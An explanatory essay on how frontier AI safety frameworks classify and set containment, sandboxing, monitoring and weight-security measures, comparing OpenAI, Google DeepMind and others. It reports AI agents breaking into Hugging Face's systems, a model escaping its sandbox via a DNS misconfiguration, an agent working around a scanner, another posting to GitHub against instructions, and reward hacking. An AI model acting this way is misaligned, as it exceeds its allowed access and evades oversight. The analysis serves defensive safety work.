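# Security measures in frontier AI safety frameworks: limiting what AI systems can access or affect

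## Frontier safety frameworks and the job of security measures

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for assessing and reducing the severe risks of its most capable models. Security measures are the safeguards in that policy that limit who can reach a model and what the model itself can reach. For most of these frameworks' short history, limiting who can reach a model got nearly all the attention, because companies worried mainly about theft. Limiting what a model can reach became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

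The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) applied the term "frontier" to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, when better ones arrive.

### How a model comes to touch files and networks

A language model on its own only produces text. It can act once a developer connects it to tools, which are programs it calls by writing a request in a fixed format. Examples are a web browser and a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands). Software around the model reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input text. The model then writes its next request. A model that works through a task in this loop, choosing its own steps, is called an agent.

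Most of the problems start with the terminal. When an agent writes a command, a computer runs it under a user account, and the operating system applies the same rules as it would to a person logged in to that account. The agent can therefore read every file that the account can read and contact every machine that the computer can contact. Some of those files may hold credentials (the passwords and access keys that programs use to log in to other services). An agent that finds credentials can use them, which extends its access to those services and to anything that can be reached through them.

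Routine tasks extend this reach. Nearly all code depends on packages, ready-made software that programmers download and install. OpenAI explained in its account of the July incident that it turned off internet access for some training and test tasks, but still let models contact Artifactory, a third-party package service, to install what they needed. A computer set up this way is nominally offline but still has one live connection. Everyday office use extends the reach much further. Once OpenAI's own staff start using a model for practical work, they can give it access to the internet, the chat service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

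A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other hardware and remove most of its safeguards.

The other is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns the score without achieving what the task was for, and breaking a rule of the test environment can be one way to do it. Reinforcement learning for agents therefore means running large amounts of code written by a model whose behaviour is still changing. OpenAI noted in an October 2026 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that models in development may not yet have finished their safety and alignment training.

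### What a framework contains

A framework is mainly a set of conditional promises. The company names a dangerous ability, describes a level of it that would call for stronger protection (the capability threshold), tests its models for that ability, and commits to particular safeguards if the result is positive. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the point at which a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) mentions question sets that compare a model's answers with those of experts, and trials that measure how much access to the model helps novices. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023.

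The level determines what the company must do next. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. At "High", a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards in place before deployment. At "Critical", a model could open new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. This last requirement is important for security because it covers harm that a model could do before any customer uses it. It became relevant in practice on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have critical abilities in cyberattack, as the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

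The scheme depends on how good its tests are. In 2023 the UK government advised companies to define thresholds through specific observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It added that no set of observations was likely to detect every risk reliably. A company can therefore keep every promise in its framework and still not notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

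The frameworks began as voluntary documents, which companies started to publish in September 2023. The UK government encouraged more companies to publish them before the AI safety summit it hosted that November. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Axios reported in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) that the company could deploy only models with a risk score of "medium" or below, and would stop developing a model whose risk it could not bring below "critical". When OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, Axios observed in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that most of the framework still dated from 2023.

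The practice spread through a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each committed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation. In the extreme case, each would not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, including only ten of the original sixteen signatories. California's Senate Bill 53 has since made part of the practice law by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

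### Three safeguards and one missing file

OpenAI's August 2026 post names three safeguards. Monitoring detects concerning behaviour and lets the company respond. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight, and it makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely. Security measures "limit what AI systems can access or affect". Companies sort their safeguards in different ways, but these three functions recur under different names, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to consider what each does when the others have failed.

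Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in one repository. The test depends on a settings file that belongs to another team, and nobody has given the agent that file. The agent cannot finish without it.

If alignment holds, the agent reports that the file is missing and asks what to do, without searching for it. If alignment fails, the agent searches the disk and tries to copy the file from the other team's folder. Security then blocks the copy, because the agent's account has no permission to open that folder and the command returns an error. Security may fail too, perhaps because somebody set the folder's permissions carelessly a year ago. The agent then gets the file, and only monitoring remains. An automated reviewer notices a read outside the task's own folder and alerts a person, who stops the session. Even very fast monitoring can act too late, since any password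 in the file is already in the agent's working text.

OpenAI has described an internal agent, built for long tasks, that worked its way around an automated scanner. The agent said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get past the scanner, and each step looked acceptable on its own. In September 2026, a different model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet from an environment that should have had no route there. The security measure had failed, but Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

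Unlike alignment and monitoring, security does not depend on why a model attempts an action. A permission check gives the same result whether the cause is confusion, a reward hack or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Alignment is a claim about those causes, and monitoring often depends on them too, because one of the best signals available to a monitor is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model is harder to catch when it leaves its intention out of that reasoning, but this omission does not weaken a permission check.

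But security measures become less effective as models get more capable. Every sandbox and firewall contains mistakes made by the people who wrote and configured it, and a model that is good at finding such mistakes may discover them. OpenAI said it learned from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which code runs with few privileges. OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model requests. Some sandboxes isolate code more strongly than others. The containers that many programmers use share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape, whereas a small virtual machine gives each sandbox its own kernel, as The Stack explained.

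Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. In the example, this is why the agent's account could not open the other team's folder. The opposite is a standing privilege, a permission that stays active even when no task needs it. OpenAI cut these back in August as part of its repair work.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards together, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. Its value depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three safeguards misses one attempt in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three miss together once in a million attempts (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). If a single flaw causes all their misses, they miss together once in a hundred attempts, which is no better than one safeguard alone.

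Sandboxes and monitoring can plausibly share flaws. A monitor that runs on the same machine as the agent, or a log that the agent can edit, fails when the sandbox fails. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, in The Indian Express, reports that one of OpenAI's recommendations of September 2026 was to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. The sole purpose of this security measure is to keep monitoring working when other security measures have failed.

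The balance between the three also shifts over a model's life. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and that alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gains broader access in deployment. This is sensible but slightly uncomfortable, because the tight limits end just as the model starts to interact with things that matter.

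### Protecting the model, and protecting others from it

A security measure can protect the model from theft or tampering, or it can protect people and systems by limiting what the model can access or affect, which is called containment. Frameworks use "security" for both, so a reader who does not separate them may credit a company with protections it never promised.

The early documents treated security almost entirely as a way to protect models from outsiders. The UK government's 2023 overview justified security controls by the risk that a model might be stolen, or might leak secret data, before the developer had applied important safeguards. The Seoul signatories promised "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". METR's comparison of December 2025 sorts the contents of twelve policies under nine headings. Weight security appears in eleven of the policies, but none of the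 headings covers limits on what a running model can reach. By then, a few companies had recognized the danger from the model itself. Google DeepMind had thresholds for misalignment, and xAI and Naver listed loss of control among their risks. But the security measures most companies described were still meant to keep attackers out rather than to contain the model. OpenAI's wording of August 2026, read literally, covers what AI systems can access or affect but not who can access the systems.

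Some controls both protect model weights from theft and contain AI systems. Blocking outgoing network connections is the clearest example. An intruder stealing weights has to send very large files out of the network, and an agent attacking an outside website has to send data out too, so the block stops both. In an earlier set of proposals for protecting weights, summarised by The Decoder, OpenAI called for AI systems that could run offline, isolated from untrusted networks. By November 2026 it was describing much the same control, a perimeter that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet, as a way to contain models in training. Least privilege also serves both purposes, because an account with few permissions is of little use to either an intruder or an AI agent.

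Other controls do only one of the jobs. Those same proposals included keeping weights encrypted until they load onto an authorised chip, which hinders a thief but doesn't restrict the model once it is running on that chip. Insider-risk programmes, which look for employees who might steal or sabotage, apply to people rather than models. A sandbox around an agent's code limits the model but doesn't stop an engineer with broad access from copying the weights out of storage. A company that publishes its weights no longer has to protect them from theft, but everyone who runs that model as an agent still needs to limit what it can access or affect.

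The two jobs also start from different positions. A thief usually begins outside and must break in, and each step of the break-in is a chance to notice him. A model begins inside, on the company's own machines, with tools that the company has handed over and a legitimate reason to be busy. Defenders can treat an unknown login as suspicious in itself, but they cannot treat an agent's activity that way when activity is what they are paying for. (The two threats meet in the case of a model that copies out its own weights, where the thief and the stolen goods are the same thing.)

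Protecting model weights from theft and containing AI agents can conflict. OpenAI wrote in August that it expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. A model that monitors a network for intruders needs to see much of that network and may need permission to change it. It could make the weights harder to steal, but it would also be an agent with wide permissions on the systems meant to contain agents. A framework that counts it only as a security gain leaves out that risk.

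## Deciding what counts as a security measure

Each safeguard in a frontier safety framework has to go under a heading. The heading usually determines which capability threshold triggers the safeguard, which team runs it and how that team tests it. Developers mostly agree that protecting model weights counts as security, but they disagree about whether limits on what the model itself can access, such as a sandbox or a blocked network connection, also count. OpenAI alone put those limits under five different headings between April 2025 and November 2026.

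### Access control in OpenAI's 2025 framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts safeguards by the source of the danger. Its Appendix C has separate parts on malicious users, misaligned models and security controls. OpenAI uses "misaligned model" to mean a model that carries out the harm itself, and the part on misaligned models also covers models that an adversary has subverted.

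Every part includes access controls, because customers, staff and models all need limits. For customers, OpenAI lists identity checks, rate limits and conditions on who may fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes), under "trust-based access" in the part on malicious users. For staff, the security controls include multi-factor login, managed devices and least privilege, which limits each person's access to what their job requires. For models, OpenAI proposes restrictions under "system architecture" in the part on misalignment. These would limit a model's internet access, tools, credentials, files and computing resources, and its ability to keep anything between sessions.

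In 2025 OpenAI counted a sandbox as a safeguard against misalignment, and it had good reason to, because the threat a safeguard addresses affects how it is tested. Under its framework, the company works out how a severe harm could come about in a given deployment, picks safeguards for each route, and then chooses how to measure whether each safeguard works. An access limit meant to contain a misaligned model is therefore tested against a model that is trying to get out. One such test is the "canary evaluation", in which OpenAI gives the model simpler, easier-to-exploit versions of the real controls. If the model cannot get past these, the real controls will probably hold, and if a later model does, the company has some warning that the real ones may fail.

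OpenAI lists more conventional checks for its security controls: outside audits, penetration tests, red-teaming (staged attacks by people on the company's side) and alignment with general standards such as ISO 27001. An auditor who confirms that staff accounts follow the standard learns something useful about the company, but not much about whether its current model could escape its current sandbox.

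The drawback of the 2025 arrangement is that, as worded, it would let a company that was satisfied with its model's alignment choose not to restrict the model's access. For the risk from a misaligned model, OpenAI has to show that "one or more" of five claims deals with each plausible route to severe harm. The claims are that the model has restricted access, that it cannot act autonomously, that it applies human values consistently, that it follows instructions reliably, and that human and AI overseers would catch it in time. By contrast, OpenAI says it "will require" security controls for every model at the High threshold.

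The thresholds matter too. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". For a model that reaches High in biology and chemistry, or in AI self-improvement, the same table lists no misalignment safeguards. (Elsewhere OpenAI gives a report on such safeguards as a "potential response" for any model at High or above, which is weaker.)

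The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an evaluation, which is not a large-scale internal deployment in any ordinary sense. OpenAI had restricted their environment anyway, so the framework's wording did not cause the incident. But an outsider would have found little in the published text to hold the company to. The closest provision was a requirement for network segmentation and workload isolation, listed among the security controls. OpenAI designed those controls against "external and internal adversaries" and did not specify whether a model could be one.

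This is odd, because OpenAI had warned of the danger in the table's entry for High cybersecurity capability. It said that a model able to act autonomously for long periods and bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. But it put the remedy in a part of the document with weaker triggers than the part on staff access.

### The model as an insider

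OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, mainly to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It divides safeguards (usually called "mitigations" in these documents) into safety mitigations and security risk management. The security chapter is meant to protect the company's critical assets, including model weights, training data and customer data, from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise.

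The chapter contains one sentence on what a model can access: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." (Egress is traffic leaving a network.) OpenAI placed it under insider threats, after sentences on screening and training employees and watching for anomalous activity.

This has some merit, because a model, like an employee, starts inside the company, and blocking outgoing traffic unless someone has approved it is a sensible default for both. But the comparison is limited, since nobody can run a background check on a model, and a model can run as a thousand copies at once. A single sentence also leaves open questions such as which models it covers, whether it applies in training, and who may grant exceptions.

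Loss of control is one of the four risk categories in the same document. Its highest tier describes a model that can acquire resources against active countermeasures and avoid detection while it carries out long plans. The chapter on safety mitigations sets no limits on such a model's access. OpenAI instead describes monitoring after release, consultation with experts and a rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. The relevant safeguard is in another chapter, in a table row about staff, and a reader who starts from the risk has to guess that it is there.

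### What moved between August and November 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed the headings it used for its measures every few weeks. When it announced on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it promised stricter "security controls" and used that term for almost everything, including isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of weights, and additional monitoring and detection.

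Eleven days later the company named three safeguards: monitoring, alignment and security measures. Monitoring was now a separate category. The company now defined security as limits on the model's access, which had previously been one of five claims under misalignment. The list no longer included the protection of weights, although the commitments in OpenAI's two frameworks still stood.

OpenAI's terms varied even within the post. In the opening paragraph it wrote of "monitoring, alignment, and containment safeguards", and a few lines later of "monitoring, alignment, and security". It also kept some monitoring in the security category, where it promised to improve how it collects and reviews security logs.

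At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presented guidelines for reinforcement learning as early material for safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is safe to go ahead with a training run. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines have three pillars: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Containment here means investing in sandboxes and the infrastructure that hosts them, then attacking both with partly trained versions of OpenAI's own frontier models. It also means attacking every service a model could access during training, including the cache that stands in for the internet.

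A model's attempt to break out of its test environment belongs under two of these pillars. Whether the attempt works is evidence about containment, and the fact that the model tried is evidence about alignment. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to adjust the graders so that training penalises models that try to hack their environments, which comes under alignment. Similarly, in the 2025 framework, an attempt to escape a container counts against the claim that a model follows instructions. A company should record the attempt under both pillars. If it logs a failed escape only as a success for the sandbox, its alignment researchers may never hear of it.

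On 18 November OpenAI arranged its safeguards in four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Its 2025 framework had included blocking under monitoring, describing systems that automatically stop unsafe requests from users and unsafe answers from models. Giving blocking its own layer is an improvement, because a company can be good at detecting problems but bad at stopping them, or the reverse. The name "sandboxing" is less clearly an improvement, because a sandbox is only one way to limit access. An agent that works on a company's real code with a real account also needs limits on that account, and the 2025 framework did name "restricted permissions" alongside containers.

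OpenAI had also put its October post on containing models in training under "Security" on its website. So the company seems to regard containment as a branch of security, but it doesn't say so explicitly in any of its lists.

### Google DeepMind's split by stage

Google DeepMind has been far more consistent. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, had two categories, security mitigations and deployment mitigations (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies). In the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels, based on a scale by the research organisation RAND, to show where the strongest efforts against exfiltration, the copying of weights out of the company, were necessary. *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the same two categories.

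Security here means preventing anyone from stealing model weights or modifying them without permission. Deployment mitigations include training a model to refuse, monitoring its use and verifying users. The chapter on machine learning research and misalignment lists "limiting affordances" first among possible deployment mitigations. An affordance is anything a developer gives a model the means to do, so limits on the model's own access are deployment mitigations.

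The advantage of the scheme is that it is clear about securing model weights. Each of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels (its term for capability thresholds) comes with a recommended security level and the reasoning behind it. For cyberattack, for example, the company considered that well-resourced states might want the model, but still judged that the highest levels of security would hold back innovation too much. The framework does not similarly set out which limits on affordances suit which level of capability.

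The larger difficulty is that the framework requires deployment mitigations only for certain kinds of deployment. For a model that reaches a misuse level, such as the one for cyberattack, it requires them only before external release. For a model that reaches a level in machine learning research or misalignment, it also requires them for "high-risk internal deployment, not further development".

If a Google model as good at hacking as the OpenAI agents of July were taking part in an evaluation, it would have reached the cyber level, so the company would protect its weights. The deployment mitigations for that level would not yet apply, and they concern misuse by customers in any case. Limits on the model's affordances are in a different chapter, which covers models that are good at AI research, or that are stealthy enough and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control. Skill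 at hacking is not a criterion. Even if the model did qualify, an evaluation during development would probably not count as a high-risk deployment.

The framework's text has this gap, but Google DeepMind's practice may not. The company states that it applies safety and security mitigations throughout a model's life, and that other considerations may lead it to stricter ones than the framework specifies. Parts of the security category also apply to the model's own behavior. The company notes that protecting weights helps against a model that tries to copy itself out, and its definition of Security Level 2+ mentions processing untrusted inputs inside sandboxes. In August OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for code that is "model-generated or otherwise untrusted", which places the model's own output among the things security engineers already know they must contain. If Google DeepMind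 interpreted "untrusted inputs" in the same way, its existing security category would cover much of the July case.

### The other developers and the outside classifications

For years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a similar pair, a security standard and a deployment standard for each level of model. The security standard was mostly about preventing the theft of weights. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the same update rolled back Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it. That makes it more important where the policy places access limits, because a commitment to pause covers even dangers that no heading mentions, and a list of safeguards does not.

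| Framework | Categories | What "security" covers | Where limits on the model's own access are |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2, April 2025 | Malicious users; misaligned model; security controls | Staff access, infrastructure, suppliers, audits | Misaligned model, under "system architecture" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Safety mitigations; security risk management | Weights, training data, customer data | Security, in one sentence under "insider threats" |
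| OpenAI, three safeguards, August 2026 | Monitoring; alignment; security measures | What AI systems can access or affect | Security measures |
| OpenAI, training guidelines, September 2026 | Alignment training; containment; monitoring | No category of that name | Containment |
| OpenAI, four layers, November 2026 | Model alignment; sandboxing; blocking safeguards; monitoring | No category of that name | Sandboxing |
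| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3.1, April 2026 | Security mitigations; deployment mitigations | Theft and unauthorised modification of weights | Deployment mitigations, as "limiting affordances" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy before February 2026 | Security standard; deployment standard | Mostly theft of weights | No category of their own |

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, has separate headings for model weight security and deployment mitigations but none for limits on a running model. Someone who uses the comparison to rank these four companies can see which of them promise to protect weights, but not which promise to limit what their agents can reach. A company that wrote a careful policy on agent permissions would get no visible credit for it.

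METR (2025) also offers companies a template for writing a framework, last updated in August 2025. The template separates safety mitigations from security mitigations and is drawn mainly from the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR warns that it does not necessarily represent an ideal framework, but companies working to a deadline will probably keep its headings anyway. There are also signs that regulation is already shaping companies' frameworks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework both contain the phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which the two companies are unlikely to have written independently.

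By contrast, the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers the layers of mitigations that a developer puts around a model and its use. It leaves out organisational security, meaning the protection of the company's staff, buildings and networks. This division is reasonable for the report's purpose. The Forum observes that a company that publishes its weights may need different mitigations from one that sells access through an interface, whereas both have offices to secure.

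Covering mitigations and organisational security in separate documents works less well for containment. The network around a training cluster is part of the organisation's infrastructure and also the barrier between an agent and the internet, so each set of authors can assume that the other has dealt with the network.

### Choosing a heading for access limits

One reason to classify access limits as security measures is that a company's security engineers already run its networks, accounts and permissions. If a framework classifies the sandbox as an alignment measure, the people responsible for that commitment may be researchers who cannot change a firewall rule. The company can still assign the work differently, but the work is less likely to go unassigned if the framework lists it under the team that would do it.

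A stronger argument is that security limits should not depend on anyone's opinion of the model. Classifying them as misalignment measures encourages companies to loosen them when there is good evidence that a model is aligned. The "one or more" rule in OpenAI's 2025 framework permits this, and Google DeepMind's framework has a similar provision for models that reach its stealth and situational awareness level. Google DeepMind can accept the risk if its mitigations are good enough, or if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This relies heavily on evidence about a model's propensities, which is among the least settled parts of the field.

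Misalignment also does not cover everything that can go wrong. OpenAI partly addressed this by including models that an adversary has subverted, but mistakes still fit poorly under a heading about misaligned models. For example, an agent may delete the wrong database because it misread an instruction.

Putting limits on the model under a security heading gives them an owner and a budget, but the existing security chapters suggest that the owner may still overlook the model. The chapter in OpenAI's 2025 framework has six groups of controls, and its rules on access concern employees. The one in the Frontier Governance Framework has only one sentence about the model. This is to be expected, because security staff are trained to keep intruders out and security standards have the same purpose. Google DeepMind concedes that RAND's scale was not designed with machine learning research and misalignment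 in mind, and says that it uses the scale because nothing better exists.

Whether a control is good also depends on the threat. A low cap on how much data can leave a network each day makes stealing weights slow and conspicuous, because weights are enormous files. The cap would not stop an agent from attacking a website, since the agent needs to send only a few kilobytes. A security team that has thought only about theft can install the cap, test it properly and record outgoing traffic as dealt with. Classifying access limits as protection against misalignment guards against this error, because whoever writes the test has to assume that the model will try to get out.

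On balance, the security heading seems better, provided that the framework names the model as one of the threats. This would take only a short addition. OpenAI's 2025 framework already requires security staff to keep a threat model covering external and internal threats, and the company could add its own AI systems to the list. It has since done something close to this in its post on preparing Astra for release, which treats unauthorised actions by the model as a separate risk pathway, present even without a malicious user, and states that this pathway applies to internal development as well as external deployment. Canary evaluations could move to the security chapter unchanged. The protection of weights should keep a separate heading within that chapter, or it may be overlooked, as it was in the August list.

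A reader judging a finished framework will learn more from what it requires for networks, credentials and tools at each stage of a model's life than from its headings. OpenAI's 2025 framework is clear only about large-scale internal deployment of models with High cyber capability. Google DeepMind's framework covers external release and high-risk internal use. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning and, as The Indian Express points out, exclude both internal and external deployment.

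OpenAI organised its November post by stage. In the headings, it puts containment under research and promises alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment. But staff start connecting the model to the company's real systems during internal deployment, so a heading about limits on access would be most useful there.

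## Choosing how strict the limits must be

Any limit on what a model can access also limits the work it can do, so a company has to decide how much useful work to give up for protection. It helps to identify the adversary first, then the harm the company fears from that adversary, and then set limits based on how capable the model is and what it is doing at the time. A company that starts from capability alone can end up with strict limits at release but almost none during a test run two months earlier.

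### The adversary and the harm

The adversary may be an outsider, an insider or the model itself, and a limit that stops one often does nothing about the others. A cap on how many requests a customer can send will slow a criminal using the model to write attack code, but it has no effect on an agent already running on the company's own machines. Different insider threats also need different controls. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough for employees who might misuse a model's dangerous abilities. For insiders who might steal or tamper with the weights, it suggests more, including dedicated insider-risk teams.

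How much failure a company can tolerate depends on the harm. OpenAI wrote its 2025 framework for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm than that. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work also covers lesser harms, but it chose the framework's thresholds with severe harm in mind. A company could set its limits correctly for the harms in such a framework and still leave them too loose to keep its agents out of another company's servers.

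Google DeepMind partly closed this gap in version 3.1 of its framework, which added "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. One of these covers stealth and situational awareness, but the framework recommends no security level for it. Google DeepMind only has to judge that its existing security is adequate.

### RAND's security levels

To decide how well to protect model weights from theft, companies can use a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that the protection should be able to stop. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its critical capability levels, and has added its own level between RAND's second and third.

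| Security level | Attacker the protection should stop | Google DeepMind thresholds with this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None |
| SL2+ (Google DeepMind's addition) | As SL2, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation |
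| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | AI progress speeds up substantially from historical rates because of the model |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber forces | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

Google DeepMind's recommended level depends on how dangerous the model is, who would want to steal it, what society could do after a theft, and how much the security would slow down research. For example, the groups that would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons have few resources, so the company thinks they are unlikely to be capable thieves. This argument seems incomplete, because it leaves out cases where someone other than the thief uses the weights. A criminal syndicate could steal a model it has no use for and sell it, or a state could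 steal one and then lose control of the copy.

The case for SL4 is stronger for models that can automate AI research, because a thief with such a model and enough computing power could soon have capabilities well beyond all the other thresholds. Google DeepMind recommends only SL3 for the lower threshold, where a model speeds up research, because it expects most of the speedup to come from systems built around the model, which a thief who stole the weights would not have.

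The level numbers are less precise than they look. Google DeepMind follows the goals of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures listed under them, so an outsider who knows that a model has "level 3" protection does not know which controls are in place. SL2+ is also easy to misread because it is aimed at much the same attackers as SL3 but lacks the measures SL3 adds to stop any one person acting alone from accessing the weights, to harden the infrastructure and to prevent data from leaving.

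RAND's scale ranks only thieves, and no comparable scale for containment appears in either company's framework.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI bases its security requirements on a model's capabilities. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

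High mostly triggers duties tied to deployment. Only the security controls have to be in place while the company is still developing the model.

Section 4.4 of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, whether or not the company plans to release the model. The safeguards must withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, and the model itself. Under the framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what a Critical standard of protection would be.

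In April 2025 OpenAI had no such standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the level. Astra reached it before the update. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability and was pausing only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August the new framework was still only a plan, and on 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Whether the partial pause satisfied the halt rule depends on whether the requirements OpenAI drew up in August count as the missing standard. Nobody could have predicted from the framework which activities would stop, though OpenAI may well have struck a sensible balance.

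Cybersecurity differs from the other categories in that its threshold measures the same skill a model would need to defeat its limits. OpenAI reported that in one assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. While getting better at biology does not help a model get past a firewall, getting better at hacking does, so a limit that was adequate for one model may no longer hold for its successor.

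### Strictness by type of work

On 18 August OpenAI began requiring its strictest security for research workloads involving Astra or cyber models, and for "all other cyber-related workloads", whatever the model's rating. A weaker model that is practising attacks therefore gets the same security.

This makes sense because companies deliberately remove one safeguard, the model's refusals, when they test for dangerous abilities, and rely on the others. OpenAI's framework calls for evaluations that approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models in the July break-in ran without their usual guardrails because OpenAI expected them to stay in the sandbox.

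There is a similar case for strict limits during training, since a model may not yet have learned the behaviour that would make it safe to trust. Strict limits are also less of a hindrance at this stage. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation" because stored copies of web pages can be used instead.

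Once staff start using the model for practical work, the same limits become much more of a hindrance, because an agent that cannot open the company's code cannot fix it. The approach OpenAI described in November therefore concentrates on sandboxing during research, and relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring once staff can give a model wider access. In internal use, according to IT之家, the company watches most closely for data leaks, attempts to get around security restrictions, and sensitive information sent to unauthorised destinations.

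OpenAI has described a similar case involving one of its internal models. Earlier models that ran into a sandbox restriction would stop and go back to the user, but this one often kept trying. During an internal evaluation on a public benchmark for training small language models, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and it got around sandbox restrictions to do so. Nobody was attacking anything, and the model was arguably being conscientious. The episode is a good argument for keeping some hard limits during internal use, even when the company has reason to think a model is well-meaning.

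External release widens access again, to people the company doesn't know. Misuse becomes the larger concern, and even a rare failure will occur often across millions of conversations.

### Three workloads

Suppose a company has a model that is High in cybersecurity, and a successor that is close to Critical. The company offers the High model to the public as a chat service with web search but no terminal, gives it to its own engineers as a coding agent, and runs a cyber evaluation on the successor.

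For the public chat model, the main adversaries are customers who want help with an attack and thieves who want the weights. OpenAI's framework would require High-standard security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release. Google DeepMind would recommend SL2+ if the model had reached the company's cyber level, and would review the remaining risk, with a safety case, before release. The model has few tools, so limits on its own reach can be fairly modest. Most of the strict limits apply to who can use which abilities. For example, OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later.

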